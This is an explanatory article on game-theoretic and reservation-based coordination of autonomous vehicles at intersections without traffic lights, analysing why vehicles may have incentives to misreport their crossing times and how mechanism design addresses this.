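# Game-theoretic coordination of autonomous vehicles at unsignalised intersections and the problem of truthful time reporting

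## Crossing without traffic lights, and why the order depends on incentives

An unsignalised intersection is a crossing without traffic lights, where the vehicles or a computer must settle who goes first. Human drivers already manage quiet ones with stop signs and right-of-way rules. Autonomous vehicles could manage busy ones too, because they can exchange radio messages as they approach and keep to a crossing time more precisely than a person can. In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone (2008) set out an influential version of this idea, in which a vehicle "calls ahead" to a computer at the intersection to reserve the space and time it needs. They argued that traffic lights suit the limits of human drivers, since lights leave a gap between one green and the next for slow or impatient people to clear the road, which autonomous vehicles don't need.

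Work on crossing without traffic lights is still mostly confined to theory and simulation. Zhong, Nejad and Lee's 2020 survey, *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*, found that researchers test these systems mainly on computers. *Optimization-based Coordination of Traffic Lights and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* (2025) cites field tests from 2019 in which coordination between vehicles replaced the lights, and *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) demonstrated non-stop crossing with scaled-down cars.

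A computer that sets the crossing order needs to know when each vehicle could arrive and when its owner would like it to. The computer can learn some of this only from the vehicle. If reporting an earlier time gets a vehicle across sooner, its owner has a reason to let it report a false one.

### Two vehicles and one patch of road

Suppose vehicle A comes from the south and vehicle B from the west, both going straight on. Each needs two seconds to clear the patch where their paths cross. A's desired passing time, when it would ideally enter the patch, is 10.0 seconds from now, and B's is 10.5 seconds from now. They cannot both enter at these times, because A would still be in the patch when B arrived.

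If A goes first and on time, B enters at 12.0, which is 1.5 seconds late. If B goes first and on time, A enters at 12.5, which is 2.5 seconds late. As a compromise, A can speed up and enter at 9.5, with B following at 11.5. The two deviations still total 1.5 seconds, but A now takes on half a second of that. So somebody has to decide the order, the exact times, and how the two vehicles share the deviation. The compromise works only if A's earliest feasible time is 9.5 or earlier.

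Dresner and Stone measure delay, the extra travel time a vehicle incurs by passing through the intersection. Arriving early can also be a disadvantage. In *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments*, Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2018) describe the desired passing time as the one with the least loss of comfort, for instance without speeding up or braking, and they penalise passing earlier or later.

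A conflict point is a place where two traffic paths meet and a collision could happen. Qin, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management*, count 32 of them for motor traffic at a standard four-way intersection: 16 where paths cross, eight where they merge and eight where they split. Where traffic drives on the right, left turns account for 12 of the 16 crossings. Zhong and colleagues give 16 conflict points for the same layout, which matches the number of crossings alone.

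Whether two vehicles conflict also depends on how finely the system divides the road. The crudest systems that Zhong and colleagues describe admit one vehicle at a time to the whole intersection. Others divide it into a grid of tiles, or keep vehicles apart only at the conflict points. Finer division lets more vehicles through at once but can take much more computing.

### Who settles the order

In the central arrangement, a computer at the intersection, called the intersection manager, receives requests and assigns crossing times. A reservation is the right it grants to occupy a given part of the intersection at a given time. Because all requests go to the manager, it can compare them. However, the manager costs money to install, and if it fails, the intersection stops working.

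In *Replacing the Stop Sign*, VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008) proposed removing the intersection manager from quiet crossings, where they thought the expense was unjustified. Vehicles instead broadcast their intended paths and times to one another, and each applies the same priority rule to the messages it receives. Some arrangements fall between central management and this approach, such as convoys whose lead vehicle negotiates for the rest.

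Going without a manager saves equipment but does not make the reports more reliable. A broadcast claim contains the same kind of numbers as a request to a manager, and the vehicles that receive it are competing for the same patch of road.

### What sensors can observe and what only the vehicle knows

Roadside detectors and the radar or laser range finders on other vehicles can measure a vehicle's position and speed. They cannot measure when its passengers would like to cross, how much they would mind waiting, or whether its software plans to accelerate over the next hundred metres. Position and speed give a fair estimate of the earliest feasible crossing time, but the estimate also depends on how hard the vehicle can accelerate, which the manager in Dresner and Stone's system gets from the vehicle's own request.

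The scheduler in *Multi-Intersection Traffic Management for Autonomous Vehicles via Distributed Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2020) uses each vehicle's distance to the intersection, speed, intended movement and desired access time. A camera could confirm the distance and speed, but nothing at the roadside could confirm the desired access time. Sensors can later establish whether a vehicle kept to the time it named, but not whether it preferred that time.

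Much of the game-theoretic literature does not address this difficulty. Qin and colleagues reviewed 88 articles and found that most studies of intersection games assume every participant knows the others' options and preferences (complete information). They list misreporting as an open problem.

### Why this is more than scheduling

In a pure scheduling problem, the inputs are true and the task is to find the best timetable. *Optimization-based Coordination of Traffic Lights and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* describes crossing as a search for the order and trajectories that minimise a quantity such as total fuel or travel time. The full search is hard, so some researchers fix the order by first-come-first-served and optimise only the trajectories. In *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections*, Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos (2025)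 computed trajectories that account for fuel and travel time, and had the vehicles replan when a pedestrian stepped into the road. The obstacles in this work are physical and computational.

A different problem arises when vehicles have different owners. Dresner and Stone expected autonomous vehicles to act in their own interest, as human drivers do, and they wanted an open protocol that private manufacturers could easily adopt. Under such a protocol, the road authority first sets the rule, and manufacturers and owners then choose their vehicles' software knowing what the rule is.

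Economists call the design of rules for this situation mechanism design. In traffic, a mechanism is a rule that turns reports into a crossing order and, in some cases, payments. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, writes that an algorithm serving several owners should still work well when each behaves selfishly. A timetable that is optimal for the reported times may be poor for the true times.

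A carmaker could program its cars to lie about times to save a second or two without appearing to commit fraud, because an inspector could not disprove a preference for 9.9 over 10.5 seconds. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues assume that a vehicle will take any legal action that gets it across sooner. Current work also assumes self-interest. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025), for example, models drivers who choose whichever route is best for them.

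### Equilibrium and truthful reporting

A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. If A drives on and B yields, B would cause a crash by driving on and A would lose time by yielding, so neither has a reason to change. It is also an equilibrium for B to drive on and A to yield.

Suppose a manager serves A and B from the earlier example in order of reported passing time. If both report truthfully, B enters at 12.0, 1.5 seconds late. But if B reports 9.9 and can be there by then, it enters at 9.9, only 0.6 seconds before its preferred time, and A has to wait until 11.9. When entering a second early is no worse than entering a second late, B gains by lying while A is truthful, so truthful reporting is not an equilibrium under this rule.

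A mechanism is incentive-compatible if truthful reporting is an equilibrium. It is strategy-proof, a stronger condition, if the truth is each participant's best report whatever the others report. Nisan uses the two terms as synonyms, while Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) distinguishes three grades of incentive compatibility. In the weakest, truthful reporting is best on average, given a participant's beliefs about the others and assuming they report truthfully. In the middle grade, it is best whatever the true facts about the others are, as long as they report them truthfully. The strongest grade is strategy-proofness.

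A rule can be incentive-compatible without being strategy-proof. Suppose two vehicles, A and B, reach an intersection and both know that A was first. The manager asks each of them who was first. If the answers agree, it follows them, and if they differ, it holds both vehicles for 30 seconds. When A answers truthfully, B does best to answer truthfully too, because contradicting A would delay it by 30 seconds. The same is true for A when B answers truthfully, so the rule is incentive-compatible. But if B falsely claims to have been first, A does better to agree and wait two seconds than to tell the truth and wait 30, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

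A rule that always sends the vehicle on the right first is strategy-proof, because no reported time can change the order. But it does so even when a passenger in the other vehicle is about to miss a flight. It is harder to design a rule that uses the reported times and still gives no one a reason to misreport them.

Many proposals measure urgency by the value of time, the money a traveller would give to save a unit of time. Someone on the way to an airport might pay a euro to save a minute, while someone going shopping might pay ten cents. *Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020) calculates what a vehicle gains by misstating this value as the change in time saved, multiplied by the true value of time, minus the change in what the vehicle pays. If a traveller values a second at one cent, and exaggerating saves ten more seconds but costs 15 cents more, the traveller loses five cents by exaggerating.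 In a scheme without payments, the last term is zero, so any exaggeration that saves time is worth making.

### The revelation principle

The revelation principle holds that if a mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, then a mechanism that asks everyone for their private information, and in which telling the truth is an equilibrium, can produce the same outcome. A designer who tries to cope with lies by using a more elaborate procedure, such as several rounds of offers and counter-offers, therefore can't reach any equilibrium outcome that a truthful mechanism of this kind couldn't.

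The proof is a construction. Let $t_i$ be what vehicle $i$ privately knows, such as its desired passing time. A strategy $s_i$ is a function that gives, for each possible $t_i$, the message $s_i(t_i)$ that the vehicle sends. Suppose the strategies $s_1, \dots, s_n$ form an equilibrium under the old rule $g$. The new mechanism asks each vehicle for $t_i$, works out $s_i(t_i)$ on its behalf, and returns

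$$f(t_1, \dots, t_n) = g(s_1(t_1), \dots, s_n(t_n)).$$

A vehicle that falsely reports $t_i'$ only makes the system send the message $s_i(t_i')$ for it. The vehicle could have sent that message itself under the old rule, but it would not have gained by doing so, because the old strategies were an equilibrium.

An auction example from Brown University also applies to a crossing. Two vehicles bid to go first, and the winner pays twice the loser's bid. Each vehicle's best bid is half of what going first is worth to it. A manager can instead ask each vehicle for the full value and halve it before running the same auction, so the vehicles have no reason to understate it.

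The principle requires each participant's equilibrium strategy to depend only on its own private information, so the strategy must be a function $s_i(t_i)$ rather than $s_i(t_1, \dots, t_n)$. If a manager asks A and B how urgent their trips are and then has the more urgent one drive on while the other yields, either pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium of the yielding game, as shown above. A vehicle in no hurry still gains by claiming to be in one, because its report changes what the other vehicle does as well as what it does itself. The proof fails here because an equilibrium only rules out gains from changing one's own action while the others' actions stay the same.

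Even where the condition holds, the principle guarantees only that truthful reporting is one equilibrium. There may be others in which everyone lies. In the 30-second example, both vehicles could settle on the false answer "B".

### Two ways of being early

Writers on intersections use "first come, first served" for at least two rules. One serves vehicles in the order in which they send their requests. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) describes Dresner and Stone's policy as giving the reservation to whichever driver sent its request first when two need the same space at the same time. The other rule serves vehicles by reported passing time, the time a vehicle gives for when it wants to cross. Sayin and colleagues analyse this second rule with a manager that considers two reports together. The survey by Zhong and colleagues uses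 the same name for both the estimated arrival at the stop line and the arrival at the edge of radio range.

Ordering vehicles by request time and ordering them by reported passing time can give opposite results. Suppose vehicle A asks at second 0 to cross at second 11, and vehicle B asks at second 1 to cross at second 10. Each needs two seconds in the intersection. If request time sets the order, A keeps its slot from second 11 to second 13, and B waits until second 13 unless it can get through before A. If reported passing time sets the order, B crosses from second 10 to second 12, and A follows at second 12.

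If the crossing order depends on request time, a vehicle gains by asking sooner, perhaps before it has any firm idea when it will arrive. It cannot easily fake the request time, because the manager's own clock records when the message came in. If the order depends on the reported passing time, asking sooner may bring nothing, and a vehicle gains by reporting an earlier time than the one it wants. Limiting how far ahead vehicles may ask addresses early requests but does little about false reports.

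### When one owner has every vehicle

None of this is needed if a single company operates all the vehicles at an intersection and cares about their combined delay. B's false report of 9.9 brought B 0.9 seconds closer to its preferred time but made A 1.9 seconds late, so an owner of both vehicles would be a second worse off and have no reason to program the false report. The company can also read the true times from its own systems. It still has to solve the scheduling problem, which is hard. One optimal-control method in the survey by Zhong and colleagues took up to five minutes to solve a case with four vehicles.

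Incentives also don't matter when the desired times are far enough apart that every vehicle can have its own, or when a regulator prescribes the reporting software and can make sure that nobody alters it. They matter again, between companies, when two rival fleets use the same intersection. They can also matter within a single fleet. If the operator lets passengers mark a trip as urgent at no charge, it has to rely on reports that even passengers in a slight hurry would like to exaggerate.

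## Reservation systems that serve the earliest request or claim

Dresner and Stone first proposed their reservation system in *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004) and described it in full four years later. It serves vehicles in order of request time, a form of first-come-first-served. Zhong and colleagues found that most research on autonomous intersections uses first-come-first-served ordering, and they trace its appeal to fairness.

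### From request to reservation

Software in each vehicle, called the driver agent, estimates the vehicle's arrival time and speed at the intersection and sends both to the manager. The request in Dresner and Stone's 2008 protocol has 15 fields. Besides arrival time and speed, they give the vehicle's identification number, its lane and intended turn, its dimensions, its limits of speed, acceleration and steering, and whether it is an emergency vehicle on a call. The vehicle agrees to keep the arrival time it sends, but no field records when its passengers would like to cross.

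The manager treats the intersection as a grid of square tiles and records which vehicle has reserved each tile at each moment. When a request arrives, it simulates the vehicle's path in small time steps and finds which tiles the vehicle and a safety margin around it would cover at each step. The path fails if another vehicle has already reserved any of those tiles for the same time. The manager first tries a path on which the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can up to its top speed, then one at constant speed. If both fail, it refuses the request.

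Suppose vehicle A has reserved a path straight across, entering at second 10.0, and vehicle B asks to cross A's path from the side, entering at 10.5. B's simulated path crosses a tile reserved for A, so the manager refuses the request. B slows down and asks again, and it may not enter until a request succeeds. A third vehicle turning right could reserve a path at 10.5, because its path uses other tiles.

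A confirmation specifies when the vehicle should arrive, how early or late it may be, and how it should accelerate inside the intersection. The manager can offer a different time from the one requested, and the vehicle holds that reservation unless it cancels. A vehicle that expects to be late cancels and tries to reserve a later slot, while one that expects to be early asks to change its reservation. A lost message delays the vehicle but doesn't cause a collision, because a vehicle without a confirmation does not enter the intersection.

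### Simulated delays

Dresner and Stone's early tests used one lane in each direction, a speed limit of 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and no turning. They compared reservations with traffic lights that had full cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds. At about one vehicle per second, the highest rate tested, traffic arrived faster than any of the lights could handle. Reservations on a grid of only two by two tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip.

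When the whole intersection was a single tile, the system worked well up to about 0.65 vehicles per second but broke down above that rate. Vehicles could not accelerate inside the intersection in this version, so one that had slowed while waiting for a slot crossed slowly, held the tile for longer and made the next one slow down too. Finer grids did not always help, and a three-by-three grid did worse than a two-by-two grid because vehicles going in opposite directions competed for the middle row.

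The full version had three lanes in each direction and a grid of 24 by 24 tiles, and one vehicle in ten turned. The average delay was at most 0.35 seconds in traffic of up to 2.5 vehicles per second. A stop-sign rule, under which the manager accepted requests only from vehicles stopped at the line, delayed vehicles by about three seconds compared with unhindered passage in light traffic, and by more as traffic increased.

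Not all of these comparisons are exact. For traffic lights, Dresner and Stone refer back to the single-lane tests, and their stop sign is more efficient than a real one because the manager can time each departure better than human drivers could. These differences are too small to explain the advantage over traffic lights, which they put at two orders of magnitude. A more important limitation is that every simulated vehicle ran the same driver agent, which requested the times it actually expected to keep, so the results only show how well the system works with honest vehicles.

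Such close timing is dangerous when something breaks. In another test, Dresner and Stone made a vehicle stop abruptly inside a busy intersection with six lanes in each direction. On average, 91 vehicles crashed if the manager did nothing. The figure fell to 3.2 if the manager stopped granting reservations, and to 1.8 if every vehicle also received an emergency message. The manager could not revoke reservations it had already granted because, Dresner and Stone explain, a vehicle would have no incentive to acknowledge that it had lost its slot.

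### Early, repeated and unused reservations

Serving the earliest request first favours cars with a longer radio range. Dresner's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Intersection Management* (2009), considers messages sent from 200 metres away, eight seconds before arrival at 25 metres per second. Some radios already reached 300 metres, so a car with one could send its request 12 seconds ahead, four seconds earlier than a car with a 200-metre range. The thesis therefore lets the intersection manager refuse requests for arrival times too far in the future, which removes the advantage.

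But such a limit gives vehicles a reason to misreport their times. Suppose A and B again want to enter at seconds 10.0 and 10.5, and the manager accepts requests up to eight seconds ahead. If both report their true times and ask as early as allowed, A asks at second 2.0 and B at second 2.5, so A gets its slot. If B reports 9.9 instead, it can ask at second 1.9 and goes first. When every vehicle asks as early as allowed, the requests come in the order of the reported arrival times.

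A vehicle has no incentive to report an arrival time it cannot keep, because it cannot use a slot it misses. But B, which would prefer to arrive at 10.5, can reach the intersection by 9.9 and so has an incentive to report the earlier time. Dresner and Stone's claim that vehicles have no incentive to misrepresent their arrival time and speed is therefore wrong for B.

The 2008 system limits repeated requests with a timeout. After refusing a request, the manager ignores the vehicle for half a second, or for half the time left until its proposed arrival if that is shorter. A vehicle four seconds away has to wait half a second, one that is 0.6 seconds away waits 0.3 seconds, and one standing at the line can send another request immediately. The timeout was mainly meant to save computing, but it also makes flooding the manager with requests pointless, because a hopeless request uses up a chance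 to make a better one. Dresner's thesis eases this restriction by letting a vehicle list several proposals in one request, in order of preference.

Another rule deals with vehicles in the same lane. The vehicle at the front may fail to get a slot because vehicles behind it, expecting to speed up soon, have already booked the space it needs. To prevent this, the manager estimates how far away each vehicle is from its own request:

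$$d = v_a (t_a - t),$$

where $v_a$ is the proposed arrival speed, $t_a$ the proposed arrival time and $t$ the current time. A vehicle that proposes to arrive in four seconds at 20 metres per second counts as 80 metres away. If the manager refuses it, it also refuses requests from farther back in that lane until a vehicle within those 80 metres gets a reservation. Booking early then brings little advantage over the vehicles in front. A vehicle could make itself seem closer by naming a false time or speed, but it would probably be unable to keep the reservation, and it would still be stuck behind the others.

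A vehicle can hold only one reservation, so it can't book several slots and choose among them later. If it asks for a change and the manager refuses, it keeps its existing slot, so it loses nothing by trying for a better one. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* instead describes the manager as deleting the old reservation before considering the new request. Under that version, a vehicle with a tolerable slot has good reason not to request a change.

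None of these rules penalises a vehicle for booking a slot and giving it up. *Motion Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Intersection Management* (Au and Stone, 2010) reports simulations in which vehicles often held reservations for quite some time before cancelling because they could not arrive on schedule. Meanwhile, their reservations may have kept other vehicles off the reserved tiles. The cause was poor prediction, not strategy, and Au and Stone's remedy was better motion planning. They point out that a vehicle also helps itself by cancelling early, since it can then look for a slot it can use. This gives a vehicle reason to release a slot it knows it cannot use. But a vehicle that is unsure whether the traffic ahead will clear does better to keep its slot until it knows, which denies the slot to any other vehicle that wants it.

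Dresner and Stone considered incentives in two other parts of the protocol. They made the message that reports a completed crossing optional, because a vehicle gains nothing by sending it. Dresner later made it compulsory in his thesis. Both also saw that ordinary vehicles might claim to be ambulances to get priority, and suggested a secret key to prevent this.

### Claims without a manager

In the system that VanMiddlesworth and colleagues designed for intersections with little traffic, each vehicle broadcasts a Claim message with its identification number, lane, intended turn, arrival time and exit time, and whether it has stopped at the intersection. It repeats the message so that vehicles coming into range receive it. A second message, Cancel, withdraws the claim.

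Two claims conflict if the paths cross and the times overlap. Four rules decide which claim has priority:

1. If both vehicles are moving, the one with the earlier exit time goes first.
2. If both have stopped, the one on the right goes first.
3. If neither is on the right, one that is going straight on goes before one that is turning.
4. If the order is still open, the vehicle with the lower identification number goes first.

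A stopped vehicle also takes precedence over any that is still moving. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues define this rule to apply even if the two paths don't cross.

A vehicle must broadcast its claim for at least 0.4 seconds before it enters the intersection, so that others have time to receive it. Until it is 75 metres away, which the designers call the lurk distance, it only listens, so that it doesn't make a claim that would lose to one already being broadcast. In the conference paper, listening first is how the designers' own driver agent behaves, but in the longer workshop version it is a rule for every vehicle.

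This system serves moving vehicles in order of the exit times they report, although its designers call the process "making a reservation". Unlike in the managed system, a moving vehicle gains no priority by sending its message first. If vehicle A has been broadcasting an exit time of 12.0 and vehicle B then claims it will be out by 11.9, A has to give way.

VanMiddlesworth and colleagues tested the claim-based system at a simulated intersection with one lane in each direction, where 15% of vehicles turned left and 15% turned right. They averaged each data point over 20 runs of 30 minutes. In light traffic, a four-way stop delayed vehicles by about three seconds on average and a traffic light by about 18 seconds, while most vehicles using claims crossed without slowing down. The four-way stop reached its limit at 0.35 vehicles per second. The claim-based system could handle about 0.7 vehicles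 per second, according to the conference paper.

In the workshop version, the system's capacity is only about 0.4 vehicles per second, with the same layout and number of runs. Neither version explains the difference. The smaller figure would still be a slight improvement on the stop sign. The simulated four-way stop also admitted only one vehicle at a time, whereas the new system let vehicles on compatible paths, such as four right turns, cross together. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because human drivers rarely share a small intersection.

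Without a manager, lost messages can be dangerous because a vehicle may enter the intersection without knowing about another. At 0.3 vehicles per second, the workshop tests ran normally when fewer than 40% of messages were lost. Five of 1,200 runs ended in a collision when 40 to 60% were lost, and seven of 200 did at 70%.

### What a vehicle could gain by a false claim

VanMiddlesworth and colleagues argue that a vehicle has little incentive to lie about its lane, path or exit time, because lying would risk a collision. If B claims it will leave at 11.9 but needs until 12.5, another vehicle may plan to enter at 11.9 and hit it. This argument is convincing for a claim that the vehicle goes on to break.

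But a vehicle can claim an earlier time than it prefers and still keep to it. If A and B claim their preferred times, 10.0 to 12.0 and 10.5 to 12.5, A goes first because it has the earlier exit. If B claims 9.9 to 11.9 and speeds up enough to meet that claim, B goes first. This puts nobody in danger, since B leaves at the time it claimed.

B may even be able to get its preferred time by bluffing. It claims 9.9 to 11.9, and A brakes to enter at 11.9. Once A has slowed too much to leave before 12.5, B replaces its claim with 10.5 to 12.5. B still has the earlier exit time, and A must wait longer. The protocol lets a vehicle replace its claim any number of times. In this case B enters at the time it is currently broadcasting, so the risk of collision does not deter it from bluffing.

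VanMiddlesworth and colleagues acknowledge that a moving vehicle can gain by falsely claiming to have stopped at the intersection. The claim gives it precedence over all other moving vehicles. Lying doesn't put it at risk, because the others keep out of its way. If there is traffic ahead in the same lane, the false claim may hold that traffic up and so delay the lying vehicle too, but a vehicle with a clear road would cross sooner.

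The protocol does not prevent this. If it became a problem, VanMiddlesworth and colleagues would check vehicles at random intersections and punish offenders, much as police check for speeding, but they propose no inspection rate or penalty. Such checks are feasible, because a camera can record whether a vehicle has stopped, and digital signatures tie each message to a vehicle. If a lie saves three seconds, worth one cent each, and inspectors check one crossing in a thousand, the fine has to exceed 30 euros to make lying unprofitable on average. A camera would not help with B's claim of 9.9, because B does cross at 9.9.

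Dresner's thesis revised the rules with the stated goal of incentive compatibility, by which he means reducing the opportunities to gain from misreporting, a weaker aim than making truthful reporting an equilibrium. A stopped vehicle now takes precedence only over vehicles whose claims conflict with its own, so a false claim to have stopped no longer holds up the whole intersection. A vehicle that makes such a claim still takes precedence over any moving vehicle with a conflicting claim. Dresner continues to rely on outside monitoring, which he compares to speed traps, to address such false claims.

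He also changed what happens when a claim loses. Suppose A has priority over B, B has priority over C, and the paths of A and C don't cross. The original rules make C wait for B even though B is waiting for A, whereas the revised rules let A and C cross together. This saves time and prevents a vehicle from blocking others with a claim it can't yet use. But when the claims of moving vehicles conflict, the earlier exit time still wins, so B can still gain by reporting an exit time of 9.9.

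### When traffic lights do better

Both sets of 2008 tests used a single isolated intersection. *Paradoxes of Reservation-Based Intersection Controls in Traffic Networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) showed that first-come-first-served reservations can cause longer delays than traffic lights in some networks, even when every vehicle reports truthfully.

Serving vehicles in order of arrival ignores the time lost in switching between directions. Suppose ten vehicles arrive alternately from a main road and a side road. Vehicles from the same road can enter one second apart, but a vehicle from the other road has to wait two seconds for the crossing point to clear. Serving them in order of arrival requires nine switches, so the last vehicle enters 18 seconds after the first. If all five from the main road go first, there is only one switch, and the last vehicle enters after ten seconds. Traffic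 lights group vehicles in this way. On a busy main road, a series of lights can also keep a group together from one intersection to the next, while reservations for side-road traffic may break it up.

Drivers' choice of route can add to the problem, because if reservations make one intersection faster, more drivers may go that way and overload a road farther on. Even so, Zhong and colleagues cite a comparison in which first-come-first-served reservations did significantly better than traffic lights in a range of scenarios. But the tiny delays that Dresner and Stone found at one intersection won't necessarily hold across a city.

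### From simulation to real vehicles

In the first test of the system with a real car, described in *Bringing Simulation to Life*, Quinlan, Au and colleagues (2010) drove a full-size autonomous car through a real intersection while a simulator supplied the other traffic. The real car was much less precise than the simulated ones, so to keep it inside its reserved space they had to raise the margin around it from 0.25 metres to one metre, allow it to be two seconds early or late, and increase the gap between vehicles leaving the intersection from half a second to four seconds.

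Quinlan and colleagues also limited the car to 7.5 metres per second and to gentle acceleration. When they gave all the simulated vehicles the same settings, congestion set in above 200 vehicles per hour per lane, compared with a highest tested traffic level of about 750 in the 2008 tests of the full system. Quinlan and colleagues still found that, even with the larger margins, reservations could do substantially better than traffic lights and stop signs, given improvements to how vehicles approach and cross the intersection.

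*LIDSA* (2026) lists recent extensions of reservation systems, including negotiation between vehicles, slot assignment with formal safety guarantees, and planning across several unsignalised intersections. According to *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars*, trials with full-size vehicles have typically involved only two or three vehicles at a single crossing under tightly controlled conditions. European standards for the messages vehicles would use to coordinate manoeuvres are unfinished.

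The mini-car experiment used four cars at one-tenth scale on a figure-eight track measuring 11 by 8 metres. They drove at up to one metre per second for more than an hour without a collision, until a battery ran out. Each car proposes a path and speed when it enters a two-metre zone before the intersection. The controller handles cars in the order they enter the zone, and either accepts each proposal or replies with later times. If negotiation fails, the controller stops scheduling and all the cars halt.

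Ordering cars by when they enter a zone is better than ordering them by a time they report in one respect, because a roadside sensor could check the entry time. A car could still gain by driving faster to reach the zone sooner. The experiment could not show whether owners would program their cars to do this, since one research team controlled all four cars.

Human drivers are another obstacle to using reservations on ordinary roads. Dresner and Stone designed a system in which people obey traffic lights and autonomous vehicles can reserve a path through a red light. They found that it improves little on ordinary lights while a significant share of vehicles still have human drivers.

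## Deciding who yields with game theory

Reservation systems settle the crossing order with a fixed rule about times. Other researchers treat driving as a game. Each vehicle is a player that can speed up, keep its speed or brake, and its payoff depends on the other vehicles' moves as well as its own. Qin and colleagues found that most studies base the payoffs on delay, speed or queue length, often with a measure of collision risk, and that few include comfort or fuel.

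### A game of chicken at the crossing

In the game of chicken, two drivers are on course to collide and each wants the other to yield. Suppose vehicles A and B would reach the intersection at the same moment, and each can either go or yield. The table shows how many seconds each vehicle would lose, with A's loss first and a crash counted as 1,000 seconds.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 1000, 1000 | 0, 3 |
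| **A yields** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A vehicle that yields while the other goes loses three seconds. If both yield, they hesitate for half a second before one of them drives on. Each is equally likely to go first, so each loses two seconds on average.

The game has two pure equilibria, meaning that neither vehicle chooses its move at random. In each, as in the earlier yielding example, one vehicle goes and the other yields.

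There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. Let $p$ be the probability that B goes. On average, A loses $1000p$ seconds by going and $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$ seconds by yielding. A has no preference between the two when

$$1000p = 2 + p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \tfrac{2}{999} \approx 0.002.$$

The same holds for B, so in equilibrium each goes with a probability of about 0.2%. Both go at once in roughly one meeting out of 250,000. At a crossing with 20,000 such meetings a day, that would mean a crash about every 12 days. The vehicles also together lose about four seconds at each meeting, compared with three in either pure equilibrium.

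The pure equilibria are better, but the calculation does not determine which one the vehicles should play. Each vehicle does better if the other yields. If A's computer picks the equilibrium in which A goes and B's picks the one in which B goes, the vehicles crash, even though both computers have solved the game correctly.

### Ways to choose an equilibrium

A shared traffic rule, such as priority for the vehicle on the right, can settle which equilibrium each vehicle should expect. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (2025) includes right-of-way rules in a game in which the vehicles' positions and speeds change continuously, and tests the resulting controller in simulation and on a full-size vehicle. However, the vehicles must agree on how the rule applies. In a model by Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues (2019), each vehicle plays the equilibrium that follows from its own belief about the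 priority order, and some vehicles ignore the proper order.

A manager could also toss a coin and announce the result. Each vehicle would then lose 1.5 seconds on average, and neither would have a reason to disobey, because each would expect the other to obey. Alternatively, the vehicles could play a Stackelberg game, in which one vehicle, the leader, moves first and the other responds. In the table above, the leader goes and the follower yields, but the vehicles still need a way to decide which one leads.

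Wei, Mashayekhy and Papineau (2018), in *Intersection Management for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, choose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In their worked example, B is catching up with A in the same lane, and a third vehicle, C, is two units ahead of A. B travels at speed 3 and the others at speed 2. If B slows down, it loses 5/6 of a point through delay. If A speeds up instead, it loses five points because it closes in on C. Both outcomes are equilibria, but B slows down because that gives the higher total payoff.

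This choice depends on the gap between A and C. A's loss from speeding up is 10 divided by the time it would take to hit C, which equals 10 divided by the gap when the speed difference is 1. Once the gap exceeds 12, A's loss is below 5/6 and A speeds up under the rule. Suppose the gap is really 14. If A reports it as 10, its apparent loss rises from about 0.7 to 1, and B has to slow down instead. A may block B's sensors, leaving B unable to check the gap.

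### A manager that computes the equilibrium

Elhenawy and colleagues (2015) had a computer at the intersection decide which vehicles yield. Vehicles send it their current speeds and locations, it solves a game based on the game of chicken, and the vehicles follow the equilibrium it finds. In simulation, this cut average travel time by 49% and average delay by 89% compared with an all-way stop. The two figures are consistent if delay made up about 55% of travel time under the all-way stop.

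An all-way stop is easy to beat because it halts every vehicle, even when nobody else is there. Dresner and Stone's reservation system also did far better than a stop sign, without computing an equilibrium. Much of the saving may therefore come from central coordination, however the manager picks the order.

*Agent-Based Game Theory Modeling for Driverless Vehicles at Intersections* (Rakha, Zohdy and Kamalanathsharma, 2013) describes an earlier controller from Virginia Tech that uses such a manager. Vehicles start exchanging data with the manager 200 metres before the intersection. The manager assumes that every vehicle will accelerate to the maximum speed and works out when each would enter and leave each area where paths cross. If two vehicles would occupy the same area at once, it uses a game to choose new speeds. It adjusts only the most critical vehicle at each step, then repeats the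 calculation half a second later.

Rakha and colleagues simulated four vehicles, one on each approach, 1,000 times. Compared with a four-way stop, the controller reduced the vehicles' combined delay by 35 seconds on average, or about 70%. They call this form of coordination a cooperative game and assume that every vehicle follows the manager's instructions for the common benefit.

Obedience is a fairly mild assumption in the game of chicken. If the manager tells A to go and B to yield, B would cause a crash by disobeying. But the manager computes its instructions from data the vehicles send, and the equilibrium gives them no reason to send correct data.

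Suppose B is 30 metres from the crossing, travelling at 15 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, or 22.5 metres, so it could yield. If B reports a speed of 18 metres per second, its stopping distance appears to be 32.4 metres. The manager then calculates that B can no longer stop in time, so the only safe solution is for A to yield.

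Roadside radar could expose this lie, and B might put itself in danger by arriving later than the manager expects. B would be safer reporting its true speed and claiming weaker brakes. With a claimed deceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared, its calculated stopping distance would be about 32 metres, again too long for it to yield. Radar can't measure how hard a vehicle could have braked. The vehicles in Rakha and colleagues' system report physical characteristics, such as weight and engine power, as well as their motion, so the manager relies on some facts that are hard to check from the roadside.

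### Level-k reasoning

A central manager works only if vehicles can communicate. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) argues that cooperative methods need more connected and automated vehicles than the roads will have in the near to medium term, so a vehicle should be able to predict the others' behaviour on its own.

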